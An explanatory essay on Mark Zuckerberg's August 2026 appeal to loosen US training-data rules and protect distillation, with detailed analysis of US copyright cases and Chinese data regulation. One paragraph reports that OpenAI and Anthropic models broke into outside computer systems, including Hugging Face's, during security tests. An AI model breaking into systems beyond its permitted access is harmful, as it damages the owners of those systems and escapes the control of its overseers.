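# Zuckerberg's August 2026 appeal to Washington on training data and distillation

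## What Zuckerberg asked for on 10 August 2026

On 10 August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, asked the United States to loosen restrictions on the training data American companies can use and to protect distillation. Training data is the text, images and other material from which an AI model learns, and distillation is the training of one model on what another produces. Meta builds AI models in competition with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Chinese companies led the world that summer in models that anyone can download and run, and Zuckerberg argued that American companies would not take the lead unless policy changed.

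The requests take up about 250 words of *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay of some 6,500 words on Meta's website. Most of the essay is about superintelligence, by which Zuckerberg means AI beyond human capacity, and who should have it. He thinks the main danger is that a few companies or governments will keep it to themselves. He wants to give it to everybody, so that people and institutions with competing interests check one another. Axios (2026), in *Zuckerberg: AI's biggest risk is one entity with too much control*, quoted him as more worried about centralization than about any of the specific risks that others discuss. He bases his case for open models on the same worry.

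### Muse Glimmer, and what "open" means

Meta released a new model, Muse Glimmer, on the day the essay appeared. A model of this kind consists mostly of numbers, called parameters or weights, that the developer adjusts during training until the model responds well. Muse Glimmer has about 30 billion of them, far fewer than the leading models, and Meta published them all. *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026), a Reuters report in BNN Bloomberg, describes a model for "agentic" tasks, in which the software carries out a job in several steps on the user's behalf. It runs on a Mac or a PC with a single graphics card, so a user's files can stay on the machine.

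The licence is Apache 2.0, a standard one that lets anyone use, change and resell the model. Hugging Face, a website where developers share such models, recommends it for coding, document analysis and personal assistants in its launch post, *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). In *Introducing Muse Glimmer* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison called the terms a step up from the "janky" licences of Llama, Meta's earlier family of downloadable models.

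Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, the technical description that accompanies the download, compares the model with two others of similar size, Google's Gemma4-31B and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B. Excluding two safety tests, Muse Glimmer scored higher than Gemma on 19 of 22 benchmarks. It scored higher than Qwen on 12 and lower on 10. These are Meta's own figures and cover only small models, but they put Meta roughly level with Alibaba, a Chinese rival, in this class on the day Zuckerberg complained of a foreign advantage.

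Muse Glimmer is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its weights and run them, though its training data and code may stay private. With a closed model, the company keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access. Zuckerberg uses the term "open source", which in software means that the public can read and reuse a program's source code. Applied strictly to AI, the term would also require the means to rebuild the model, but people commonly use it more loosely. Fortune (2026), carrying an Associated Press report on the essay, described open-source AI as technology whose developers make "key components" available to examine, modify and build upon. The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg's 6500-word vision* was more exact, explaining that users can download and alter Muse Glimmer but do not get all the ingredients that went into it.

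The main thing missing is the training data. Meta describes it in one sentence, as publicly available material, third-party data and information from Meta's own products and services, which outside vendors and Meta staff curated and enriched. Readers cannot tell from this which books, articles or posts the model learned from.

### The weeks before the essay

Meta had only just returned to open weights. It had published the weights of its Llama models for years, but it kept Muse Spark, the first model from its new Superintelligence Labs, closed when it announced the model on 8 April 2026. *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, treated this as a break with Meta's earlier strategy. When Muse Glimmer came out, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka pointed out in *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes* that developers could still reach Muse Spark only through Meta's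 own online interface. On 10 August, Meta promised to release weights for a version of Muse Spark 1.2 as well, and it did so on 15 October (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026).

In the meantime, the Chinese company Moonshot had released Kimi K3. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*, it matched the leading closed models, and anyone could download, modify and deploy it. Reuters listed it with Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek's V4-Flash as Chinese models that rivalled the top American systems, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google kept their best models closed.

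Kimi K3 was released as OpenAI and Anthropic were disclosing that their models had broken into outside computer systems during security tests. Hugging Face, one of the victims, said it had defended itself with a Chinese open-weight model because closed models come with restrictions on cybersecurity work. Zuckerberg cites the episode in his essay as evidence for open models but does not mention that the model was Chinese.

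The heads of the AI companies responded to these events with public statements, which Axios listed by date. On 14 July Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an industry-funded standards body, under federal oversight, to test advanced models before release. On 24 July Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, argued for openness and won support from Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI for a letter titled "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". On 27 July Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for mandatory safety testing and tighter controls on the chips and distillation that help China build strong open-weight models, but he did not back a blanket ban. On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked Washington to create international tools for slowing AI development if it begins to exceed human control. Sam Altman of OpenAI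 took a position somewhere in between. His company backed investment in open AI, and he also wanted the government to have the means to slow development.

Zuckerberg published *The AI Future Is for Everyone* in The Wall Street Journal on 28 July. Its title and much of its wording are nearly the same as those of the August essay, but in it he does not mention training data, distillation, foreign models or export controls. He added his requests on data and distillation in the thirteen days between the two texts. He mentions open source once in the July article, arguing that the history of open-source software shows wide access to be the best protection in fields like cybersecurity. The summary in the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026) also reports no request on data or distillation.

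Two people said to Reuters that the Trump administration had told AI developers in early August that its voluntary safety tests would not cover open-weight models. The detail appears in 凤凰网's *Meta发布新蒸馏版模型 扎克伯格谈开源竞争* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Reuters report.

### The passage on open source

The twelve-sentence passage is in a section of the essay headed "Ensuring American Leadership". Just before it, Zuckerberg describes AI as probably the most competitive industry in history, where rivals copy an innovation within months and even a two-month lead is valuable. He writes that policy affects that lead mainly through how fast the country can build infrastructure, any steps that slow American laboratories, and export controls that slow foreign ones.

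He then says the United States and its allies should lead the open-source ecosystem, which he expects to make up "a large percent of global AI use".

Zuckerberg then writes that foreign laboratories "currently hold several advantages here", since American ones "have to comply with many additional restrictions on training data". His claim that foreign laboratories are ahead in some respects was easy to believe after Kimi K3, but his claim about the cause is much harder to check. He mentions several advantages and gives a single reason for them. He also doesn't say what the restrictions are "additional" to. He could mean that American law is stricter on paper than, say, Chinese law, or that the laws are alike and American courts and rights holders enforce theirs more strictly. A legislator would respond differently to each complaint.

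Zuckerberg's first request follows from this diagnosis. He says American policy "must reduce this additional friction" if the country's open models are to lead in the long run.

Zuckerberg rejects another possible response to the lead of Chinese models, which is to keep Americans from using them. He does "not believe restricting access to foreign open source models is an effective solution". He wants the United States to remove the hurdles facing American open models so that they can be the best in the world. In his view, restrictions would leave people and companies with worse AI and make control over AI more centralized. The first objection is a practical one about quality, while the second comes from the essay's general philosophy and will carry less weight with readers who do not share his fear of centralization.

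The last five sentences contain the request on distillation. Zuckerberg writes that to lead in open source, the country must rethink its policies "in several areas, including distillation and data use in training". He argues that models learning from other models is "an important principle of how the open source ecosystem works". (Meta itself distilled Muse Glimmer from Muse Spark.) He then adds that "All AI models are derived from human knowledge." He doesn't explain what follows from this, but presumably he means that every developer has built on what other people wrote, so none is well placed to object when somebody else builds on its model. If so, this reasoning connects his two requests, because it would excuse training both on other people's writing and on other companies' models.

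"Some have tried to frame distillation as harmful," Zuckerberg writes. He names nobody, but Amodei had asked for controls on distillation two weeks earlier. Zuckerberg wants the country to defend the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". He adds that the world already works this way, and that the United States "will not be able to lead if we restrict ourselves on this front".

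Taken apart, the passage contains four positions that a reader can accept or reject separately:

- Foreign laboratories have an advantage in open models because American ones face more restrictions on training data.
- American policy must reduce those restrictions.
- The country should protect distillation, as a case of learning from what one can observe.
- Americans should remain free to use foreign open models.

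Someone could think that Americans should be free to run Kimi K3 but that authors deserve payment for training data. Someone else could want looser rules on data and a ban on copying a competitor's model.

Zuckerberg does support some restrictions on foreign AI. A few paragraphs earlier he praises American export controls on advanced chips, which he says have succeeded in slowing foreign laboratories, and he calls it "the right strategic move" to continue them. So he and Amodei agree on chips but disagree on distillation. Zuckerberg would limit what foreign laboratories can buy, but not what Americans can use. This position is coherent but awkward, because the controls slow the companies whose models he wants Americans to be free to run. If restricting access to those models lowers the quality of AI available to Americans, slowing their makers may lower it too. He would probably reply that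 this matters little once American open models are the best, but they were not the best in August 2026.

### What he did not specify

The passage has few specifics for a policy request. Zuckerberg names no statute, court case, bill or agency, and he gives no example of material that a foreign laboratory could use and Meta could not. He does not mention copyright or privacy, which a reader might expect in a discussion of training data. Near the end of the essay he lists policy implications, where he writes about infrastructure, cooperation with the government and the danger of slowing American companies down, and says that restricting the open-source ecosystem would be a mistake. He does not mention training data or distillation in that list.

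He also does not say whether the restrictions should be loosened for all American labs or only for open-weight models. He describes restrictions on "American labs", which include those that sell only closed models, but promises a benefit for "American open source models". Loosening the restrictions for all labs would help OpenAI and Anthropic as much as Meta. Loosening them only for open-weight models would favour companies that publish their weights, and someone would have to decide what counts as publishing.

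The gap is wider on distillation, because the word covers quite different practices. A company may distil its own large model into a small one, as Meta did, and hardly anyone objects. It may distil another company's open-weight model, usually within the terms of that model's licence. Or it may collect answers from a rival's closed model and train on those. The rival's terms of service, the contract a customer accepts to use the model, often forbid using its answers to build a competing one. Zuckerberg does not say whether he defends distillation that breaches such terms.

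His wording supports two readings, and the broader one fits the text better. He may have meant only that developers can learn from models that others have chosen to share, since he introduces the subject as a feature of the open-source ecosystem. But "anything you can observe" also covers the answers a closed model gives to a paying customer. And the people who had "tried to frame distillation as harmful" were not objecting to companies that distil their own models. Even on the broader reading, nothing in the text commits him to saying that a company may ignore a contract it has accepted.

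Congress could likewise "protect" distillation in two ways. It could decline to pass new restrictions, or it could act, for instance by making clauses against distillation unenforceable, which would take away a right that closed laboratories now claim under their contracts. The principle is also not limited to American companies. If an American company may learn from anything it can observe, it is not obvious why a Chinese company may not learn from American models in the same way. Zuckerberg wants to slow foreign laboratories by withholding chips, but he does not discuss this question.

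### The argument in numbered premises

Zuckerberg's argument has seven stated premises and needs at least two more that he does not state. The first is that the changes he asks for would be enough to put American open models in the lead. He writes only that the models cannot lead without the changes, and a country could loosen its rules and still stay behind for another reason, such as a shortage of electricity or its best laboratories keeping their models closed. The second concerns what the changes would take from people who are not part of the race. In the list below, "open-weight" replaces his "open source".

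1. Open-weight models will make up a large part of the world's AI use, and it is important that the United States and its allies lead in them.
2. Foreign laboratories currently hold several advantages in open-weight models.
3. They hold these advantages because American laboratories must comply with many additional restrictions on training data.
4. American open-weight models will not lead over time unless US policy reduces those restrictions.
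5. People should be free to learn from anything they can observe, and distillation is learning of this kind.
6. The United States will not be able to lead in open-weight models if it restricts distillation.
7. Restricting access to foreign open-weight models would not be an effective way to secure that lead, and it would leave Americans with worse and more centralized AI.
8. (Unstated.) If the United States eased its rules on training data and protected distillation, American open-weight models would become substantially more competitive.
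9. (Unstated.) That gain would be worth its cost to others, including the authors and publishers whose work serves as training data and the companies whose models competitors would distil.
10. Therefore the United States should ease its restrictions on training data, protect distillation and leave foreign open-weight models available.

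## The rules on training data in the United States and in China

The "additional restrictions" Zuckerberg complained about could be in the written law or in how it is enforced. He used the word "foreign", which covers countries with looser written laws, such as Japan, whose copyright act has allowed most copying for AI training since 2019. But the open-weight models that worried Washington in August 2026 came from China, so Chinese law is the relevant comparison.

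Congress has never passed a law on AI training data. American laboratories face restrictions under older copyright and computer-access laws, website terms, state privacy statutes and, since January 2026, a California disclosure law. Copyright is the main source of lawsuits. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI cos in United States* (2026) counted 138 American copyright suits against AI companies on 29 August 2026.

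### Copying protected works: *Kadrey v. Meta*

A copyright owner has the exclusive right to copy the work. Training involves copying, because the developer must download a book, store it and convert it into a form the model can process. Copying any book without a licence is therefore an infringement unless the developer has a defence. Copyright owners mostly enforce this right themselves, by suing in federal court. Those who registered their work in time can claim statutory damages, which require no proof of loss. These usually run from $750 to $30,000 per work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful.

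The defence is fair use, the doctrine that allows some unlicensed copying. Section 107 of the Copyright Act lists four factors, which a judge weighs together without any fixed formula:

1. The purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial. Courts ask above all whether the use is "transformative", meaning that it serves a new purpose and does not merely replace the original.
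2. The nature of the work. Fiction gets more protection than a collection of facts.
3. How much of the work the defendant copied.
4. The effect on the market for the work, or on its value.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors, including Richard Kadrey and the comedian Sarah Silverman, accused Meta of training its Llama models on their books without permission. Meta had taken the books from "shadow libraries", websites such as LibGen and Anna's Archive that offer pirated copies. Both sides asked Judge Vince Chhabria of the federal court in San Francisco to rule on fair use without a trial, and he ruled for Meta on 25 June 2025.

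In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, Chhabria (2025) found on the first factor that Meta's use was highly transformative. People read novels for pleasure or instruction, while Meta used them to build a tool that can translate, edit and write code. The second factor favoured the authors because their books are creative works. The third favoured Meta. Copying whole books normally counts against a defendant, but Chhabria thought it reasonable here because a model learns better from whole books than from fragments.

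The remaining factor was the effect on the market for the books, which Chhabria regarded as the most important. The authors argued that Llama could reproduce parts of their books, but it produced no more than about 50 words from any one book, even with prompts designed to extract the text. They also argued that Meta had deprived them of the fees they could have charged for training licences. Chhabria rejected this as circular, because every fair use deprives the owner of a fee for that use.

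Chhabria was much more interested in a third kind of harm, which lawyers call market dilution. A model trained on romance novels can produce any number of new ones that compete with the human-written novels without copying any passage from them. Authors Alliance's *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now, but Court Leaves Door Open* (2025) says he asked about this repeatedly at the hearing. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's case summary, *Kadrey v Meta Platforms Inc*, he considered such "indirect substitution" highly relevant to this type of dispute. But the plaintiffs had hardly raised it and offered no meaningful evidence for it. In a passage of the opinion reproduced by the Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman (2025), Chhabria wrote that the question would have gone to trial if they had offered any evidence a jury could have relied on.

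So Meta won because of what its opponents failed to prove. Chhabria expected that training on protected books without permission would be unlawful in most cases. In a July 2026 table of rulings, the law professor Jorge Contreras summarized the holding as "usually not fair use", with Meta winning "due to poor lawyering" (Contreras 2026). The ruling also binds only the thirteen authors who sued, because the case was not a class action. Chhabria rejected an argument close to Zuckerberg's, that making developers pay for copyrighted text would harm the public interest. He thought that if the books were as valuable for training as the companies said, the companies would find a way to pay for them.

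Market dilution may decide many of the later cases, but judges disagree about whether it counts. One argument for counting it is that the statute refers broadly to the effect on a work's market or value, and large numbers of machine-written novels could clearly reduce both. But copyright has traditionally protected authors from copying, not from new competitors. Judge William Alsup took this second view in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, two days before Chhabria's ruling. He compared training a model to teaching schoolchildren to write well, which also produces competing authors. Chhabria rejected the analogy, as the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) notes, because a teacher does not enable one person to produce countless books in a fraction of the usual time.

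The authors have not been able to appeal Chhabria's fair-use ruling. In June 2026 they asked him for permission to do so before the rest of the case was over, citing the conflicting decisions (Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say* reports the request). At the end of July Contreras wrote that there was no such appeal and that a trial was scheduled on other issues.

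### Pirate libraries and the claim about torrented books

Those other issues concern how Meta got the books. It downloaded much of the material with BitTorrent, a system in which users download pieces of a file from one another while uploading pieces to others, so a company that uses it may distribute pirated books as well as copy them. Chhabria's ruling covered the copying. Two days later, he dismissed a claim that Meta had stripped copyright notices from the books, because removing a notice is unlawful only if it serves to hide an infringement and he had just found none. The claim that Meta illegally distributed the books remained in the case.

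Meta responds that the uploading was "part-and-parcel" of a fair use. Van der Sar explains in *Rightsholders Can't Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta's Seeding Defense* that Meta describes sharing as inherent to BitTorrent and says that torrents were the only way to get Anna's Archive in bulk. The weak point in this argument is that users can often change the upload settings. A Meta engineer had written a script to prevent "seeding", which is uploading after a download is complete, but the script apparently didn't prevent uploading during a download. Three plaintiffs in related cases tried to find out whether OpenAI and Anthropic had managed to torrent without sharing. Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson refused to allow this because an expert can examine the software instead. But on 11 September 2026 he ordered Meta to hand over the record of every command its staff had typed on the servers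 it used for torrenting.

More details came out in October. *Meta's torrenting witness, now public* (2026), from PayAuthors, a website that follows these cases for authors, covers the testimony of James Beldock, whom Meta chose to speak for it. Meta had no policy on BitTorrent until 2025 and no record of who approved the use of LibGen, and one engineer downloaded about 7 million LibGen files directly in 2023. On 19 October Hixson ordered Meta to name everyone who had decided to download the libraries or to torrent them. According to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge orders Meta to name everyone who decided to download LibGen* (2026), Meta must also explain how it acquired nine terabytes of shadow-library data that were deleted in July 2023, and what it did with works it never used for training.

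In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge Alsup found that Anthropic could lawfully train its Claude models on copyrighted books, and could also buy printed books and scan them. But Anthropic had also downloaded more than seven million pirated copies to build a permanent general library, which Alsup treated as a separate use and found was not fair use. Judge Chhabria, in the same district, considered similar downloads by Meta a step towards training, so the lawful purpose of the training mostly excused them.

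Anthropic then settled with the authors for $1.5 billion, which the court approved in July 2026, according to *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026). The class covered roughly 480,000 works, so the settlement came to about $3,000 per work. Statutory damages would have been around $360 million at the minimum of $750 per work and about $72 billion at the maximum for wilful infringement, which explains why Anthropic did not want to risk a jury trial.

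Anthropic's settlement, the largest known cost of American restrictions on training data, was for pirating books. Buying all seven million copies at, say, $20 each would have cost $140 million, less than a tenth of the settlement, plus the cost of scanning. It would have been slow, and some books are hard to find. Still, on Alsup's reading of the law, a laboratory can train on nearly any book it is willing to buy.

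### *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* and the first appeal

The ruling most unfavourable to AI developers concerns a much smaller company, Ross Intelligence, which built a search engine that answered lawyers' questions with relevant passages from court opinions. To train it, Ross used memos that a contractor had written using "headnotes" from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database. Headnotes are short summaries of points of law that Westlaw's editors add to each opinion. Thomson Reuters sued in 2020, and Ross shut its service down the next year, citing the cost of the litigation.

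In 2023 the trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, largely left fair use for a jury to decide. In *Thomson Reuters Enter. Ctr. GmbH v. Ross Intel. Inc*, Bibas (2025) withdrew that opinion and ruled against Ross, holding that it had infringed 2,243 of the 21,787 headnotes at issue. The ABA Journal reported that Ross's commercial use of the material and its intent to compete with Westlaw were decisive. Bibas also counted harm to a potential market for AI training data against Ross, a kind of harm that Chhabria dismissed as circular four months later.

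On 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld the decision. It was the first American appeals court to rule on fair use in AI training, according to the Reuters report in Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). The court initially sealed its reasoning, but the press soon published passages. Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case", as quoted in TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026). Ross had copied the headnotes to help build a rival to the product they came from. Training was only an intermediate step towards building that rival, and she considered the use "minimally transformative at best".

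The scope of the ruling is disputed. Mills reads it as barring fair use wherever a market for training licences exists or is emerging. That would hurt Meta, since such a market is growing and Meta itself pays for some content. (A licence between Meta and Fox Corp. was among the documents in *Kadrey*.) The passages that TechSpot quotes support a narrower reading, in which Ross lost because it was a direct competitor. Before the hearing, Jahner's *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (2026) listed differences between the case and the suits against Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic: Ross's system was not generative, the headnotes involved little creativity, and the competition with Westlaw was more direct. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticizes the court for protecting the headnotes at all. Its objection rests on the "merger"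 doctrine, under which nobody can own the wording of an idea that can be expressed in only a few ways.

The table shows which side each factor favoured. For *Ross* it gives Bibas's weighing in the trial court.

| Factor | *Kadrey*: training Llama | *Bartz*: training Claude | *Bartz*: keeping pirated books | *Ross*: training a search engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Meta | Anthropic | Authors | Thomson Reuters |
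| Nature of the work | Authors | Authors | Authors | Ross |
| Amount copied | Meta | Anthropic | Authors | Ross |
| Market | Meta | Anthropic | Authors | Thomson Reuters |
| Fair use? | Yes | Yes | No | No |

In every column the side that won on purpose and market won the case.

### American copyright law at the end of 2026

The Third Circuit's decision binds federal courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, but not those in California or New York, where most of the large developers are being sued. Early in the year, the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) saw a consensus forming that training a general-purpose model is highly transformative, alongside sharp disagreement on other issues. *Ross* does little to disturb that consensus, because the search engine in that case was not a general-purpose model. A developer that wins on training can still lose over its model's outputs. In October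 2025 a judge in New York refused to dismiss a class action against OpenAI over ChatGPT's outputs (Smith, *OpenAI Gets Denied Dismissal in Copyright Infringement Claim*).

For Meta this means that its victory in *Kadrey* gives it little protection from anyone but thirteen authors, and others have come forward:

- Entrepreneur Media, a magazine and book publisher, has the first trial. PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria moves the first Meta book-piracy trial up to May 3* (2026) gives the date as 3 May 2027, after a hearing on 25 February on motions that could decide the cases without a trial.
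- Chicken Soup for the Soul, the academic publisher Cognella and Cambronne, a company of the journalist John Carreyrou, have sued over the same shadow libraries.
- Elsevier, Cengage, Hachette, Macmillan, McGraw Hill and the novelist Scott Turow have brought a class action against both Meta and Zuckerberg personally. A court in New York transferred it to California in October, and PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria rules the publishers' transferred suit against Meta is related* (2026) expects Chhabria to hear it.
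- Three further groups of authors, led by plaintiffs named Hobbs, Older and Sheard, joined the related cases on 28 October, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria finds the Hobbs, Older and Sheard author suits against Meta* (2026).
- Textbook authors filed a proposed class action over Llama in July (Law360's *Meta Hit With Textbook Authors' IP Suit Over AI Training*).

Meta also faces suits over pictures and film. In June a federal judge let an adult-film studio proceed with its claim that Meta downloaded its films to train AI. He thought the allegations were enough to infer a "coordinated effort" to gather data (Law360's *Meta Must Face Porn Studio's IP Suit Over AI Training*). In August a judge dismissed a 3D artist's suit against Meta over the removal of copyright information but gave the artist a chance to correct it (Law360's *Meta Staves Off 3D Artist's AI Training Suit, For Now*).

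The publishers' class action is probably the most dangerous of these. It puts a large group of owners, who could claim statutory damages on a great many works, before the judge who has explained what evidence of market harm he would like to see. A settlement at Anthropic's price of $3,000 per work would cost Meta $1.5 billion for every 500,000 works. The plaintiffs might still fail to prove dilution, because they would have to show that machine-written books reduce sales of their own books.

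### Scraping, personal data and disclosure

Most training data comes from scraping, the automated collection of web pages. A site's owner can challenge scraping under its terms of service or the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking. Neither has worked well against the copying of public pages. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), an appeals court found that scraping pages open to everyone probably does not violate the hacking law. LinkedIn later won on its contract claim, and hiQ accepted a judgment of $500,000. In January 2024, Meta lost a case against the scraping company Bright Data because the terms of Facebook and Instagram did not cover collecting public pages without logging in. Four months later, X lost to the same company because the judge would not let it use contract law to control the copying of posts that belonged to its users.

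Site owners have a better chance in court when a scraper gets past a technical barrier. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 forbids bypassing measures that protect copyrighted works and sets damages of $200 to $2,500 per act. Fair use may not be a defence. Ted Entertainment, which produces a YouTube channel, has brought a claim against Meta under this law over videos. Mills reports that Canadian news publishers brought one against Anthropic in October 2026. These cases are recent, and none has yet produced a result comparable to the *Bartz* settlement.

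Privacy law in the United States restricts training less than a European reader might expect. There is no general federal privacy statute. The best-known state law, California's, excludes most lawfully public information and leaves enforcement mainly to the state. The expensive exceptions concern biometric data, such as the geometry of a face. Facebook paid $650 million in a settlement, approved in 2021, under an Illinois law that lets individuals sue. In 2024 Meta agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion under a similar statute. Both cases were about recognizing faces in users' photographs, so they have little bearing on the text that trains a language model. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, can also order a company to destroy a model. It did so in 2021 with Everalbum, a photo app that had trained face recognition on its customers' pictures without proper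 consent.

The newest duty is disclosure under California's Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act (AB 2013), which took effect on 1 January 2026. A developer must publish a summary of the datasets used to develop its system, covering where they came from, roughly how large they are, whether they include copyrighted or personal material, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and when it collected them. The act has no penalty of its own, and the state's attorney general would probably enforce it under general consumer law. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in December 2025 to overturn the act, arguing that it forces companies to reveal trade secrets.

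Writing such a summary takes little work, but a rights holder can learn from it whom to sue. The duty applies to any developer that makes its system available to Californians, including Chinese developers, though California would find it harder to enforce against a company in Beijing.

### The written rules in China

China has a national rule on AI training data. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services in July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August. Under Article 7, a provider must use data and underlying models from lawful sources and must not infringe intellectual property. If the data include personal information, the provider needs the person's consent or another legal basis. It must also work to make the data more accurate, objective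 and diverse. Article 19 requires it to explain the source, scale and type of its training data to regulators on request.

The Measures apply to services for the public in mainland China. They do not apply to a company that only does research or only serves customers abroad. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot all offer chatbots to the Chinese public, so that exception does not cover the models behind those chatbots.

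China's Copyright Law limits exceptions more strictly than American law does. Article 24 lists twelve uses that need no permission, such as private study and quotation, and a thirteenth item allows others only where a law or regulation provides for them. Commercial AI training is not on the list. Read literally, the article gives a Chinese developer a weaker defence than Meta had in *Kadrey*, where the judge could consider a new kind of use on its merits. However, a 2011 policy opinion of the Supreme People's Court lets Chinese judges consider factors that closely resemble the four American fair-use factors where technical innovation requires it.

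China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 is broader than any federal law in the United States. It requires a legal basis for processing personal data and allows fines of up to 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 5 percent of a company's annual turnover. A company may make reasonable use of information that is already public unless the person objects, which helps anyone who scrapes the Chinese web.

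Technical standards set out the detailed rules. TC260-003, a document published in February 2024, told providers to sample each source before collecting from it and to reject it if more than 5 percent of the sample was illegal or harmful. Providers were not to collect pages whose owners had refused collection through robots.txt, a file listing the parts of a website that automated visitors should not access. They also needed a licence or contract for data they got from others, and somebody responsible for intellectual property. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, replaced this document in November 2025. It is formally voluntary, but a provider has to pass a security assessment before it can offer a chatbot to the public, and the standard describes what assessors look for.

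"Illegal or harmful" covers much political content, including anything that endangers national unity or the socialist system. On this point at least, Chinese laboratories are more restricted than American ones, which have no comparable duty to screen their training data for opinions.

### How far China enforces them

Chinese regulators care most about what chatbots tell the public. By the end of March 2025 they had registered 346 generative AI services, each after an assessment. In April the Cyberspace Administration began a campaign against the misuse of AI, including careless management of training data, and it soon reported action against some 3,500 products. Its published results, however, deal mainly with unregistered services, fake videos and harmful content. No known Chinese penalty for training on pirated books is close in size to the *Bartz* settlement.

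Chinese courts have decided several cases on generative AI and copyright, and the best-known centered on what the systems produced. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court held a company liable because its image generator produced pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. The court awarded 10,000 yuan, about $1,400, but refused to order the deletion of training data because the company had used someone else's model and done no training itself. Later that year the Hangzhou Internet Court ruled against a platform where users could train small add-on models on pictures of Ultraman. The platform had to pay 30,000 yuan, and an appeals court upheld the ruling in December 2024. The Hangzhou judges were lenient about training itself. Their reasoning was similar to that of the two judges in California, and they suggested that copying works for training could count as reasonable use if it did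 not aim to reproduce the works' original expression or unreasonably harm their owners.

Other plaintiffs have challenged the training itself. Four illustrators sued the social network Xiaohongshu in Beijing over an image generator trained on their drawings, and the court heard the case in June 2024. The streaming company iQiyi sued the AI developer MiniMax in Shanghai over the use of its videos, reportedly seeking about 100,000 yuan ($14,000).

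Chinese developers worry less about copyright suits because they risk smaller awards and are harder to sue successfully. A Chinese court can award up to 5 million yuan when the actual loss is unclear, but awards are usually much smaller. China has little that resembles an American copyright class action. It also lacks American-style discovery, which forces a defendant to hand over internal documents, so an author can hardly prove that a book was in the training set. Most of what is known about Meta and LibGen became public because American judges made Meta produce it.

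DeepSeek, by contrast, disclosed its sources itself. Its 2024 paper on the model DeepSeek-VL lists 860,000 English and 180,000 Chinese e-books from Anna's Archive among the training data. DeepSeek had no reason to invent this, and it evidently did not expect trouble from disclosing it. Anna's Archive wrote in January 2025 that it had given fast access to about 30 companies, most of them Chinese, and it also mentioned American customers in general terms. Its account is less reliable than DeepSeek's because the site has an interest in appearing indispensable.

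### Suing a Chinese developer in America

American copyright owners can try to hold Chinese developers liable in American courts. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued MiniMax in Los Angeles in September 2025 because its video generator, Hailuo, produced their characters for American users. ChatGPT Is Eating the World still included the case on its August 2026 map. Ted Entertainment has sued both Meta and ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent.

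The obstacles are greater when the developer has fewer ties to the American market. An American court has power over a foreign company that deliberately does business in the country, and selling subscriptions to Americans is probably enough. But American copyright law does not normally apply to copying done entirely abroad. If a company in Shanghai downloaded the books and trained its model in China, the plaintiff needs an act in the United States, such as showing an output to an American customer or downloading from an American server. This is presumably why the studios' complaint relies so heavily on Hailuo's output.

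Open weights make the plaintiff's task even harder. Someone in Ohio who downloads a Chinese model and runs it at home pays the developer no subscription fee and sends it no record of the outputs. The copyright owner could argue that the weights themselves are an illegal copy of the books, but the law is unsettled on whether a model "contains" its training data in that sense. In November 2025, the High Court in London rejected a similar argument under British law in Getty Images' suit against Stability AI over an image model trained outside the country.

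A plaintiff would also have trouble getting evidence and collecting damages. China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in China to a foreign court without official permission, so an order to produce evidence, like those Hixson has made against Meta, could fail. If the plaintiff wins anyway, it can seize assets in the United States or ask for an order against American sales. Collecting in China requires a Chinese court to recognize the judgment, which is unlikely in a copyright case. ByteDance has enough American business to make a suit worthwhile, but a laboratory that only posts its weights for download has very little to lose in the United States.

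### Where the difference lies

If Zuckerberg meant that American law is stricter on paper, he was mostly wrong. China, unlike the United States, has a national rule specifically on training data, a general privacy law and a duty to screen for political content. Its list of copyright exceptions is also narrower. American fair use is more generous to developers than any of these rules.

It is also not clear that American officials are stricter. They have largely left enforcement on training data to private plaintiffs, apart from a few privacy cases, while Chinese regulators inspect every public chatbot. The Chinese state puts far less effort into pursuing copyright infringement in training than into these inspections. There is less evidence on this for China than for the United States, because Chinese companies reveal little and Chinese courts do not publish every judgment.

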